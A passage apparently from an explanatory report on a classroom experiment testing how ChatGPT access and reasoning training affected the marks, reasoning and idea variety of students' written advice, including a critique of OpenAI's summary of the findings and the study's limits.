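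All students then wrote up to 180 words of advice on how the university could get alumni to notice and use its merchandise shop. ChatGPT raised the average mark by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from about 2.1. The training did not raise marks, but trained students more often explained why their ideas would work (by about 0.55 SD) and when they would fail (0.85 SD). Their ideas also varied more, both within each answer and between students. Training had these benefits even when students had ChatGPT.

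Graders tended to give lower marks to answers that explained mechanisms or described how an idea might fail, so students who cared only about marks would have had little reason to keep reasoning this way. Asirvatham and colleagues suggest that teachers who want varied ideas need to reward them.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) presents the two treatments as complementary and says that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT". That claim goes further than the evidence in the paper, which says that the design does not trace how students were thinking. The researchers, who included OpenAI employees, had also asked trained students to use what they had learned, and a student could have passed that request on to ChatGPT. Only 13 classes were randomised, so one unusually keen class could affect the results.

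The experiment measured the quality and variety of assignments, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether students with ChatGPT acquired any lasting knowledge. No student who had used it was tested later without it. Among students who never had ChatGPT, those trained with the game reasoned differently from those who were not, so the game also changed unassisted work, at least in the same class session.
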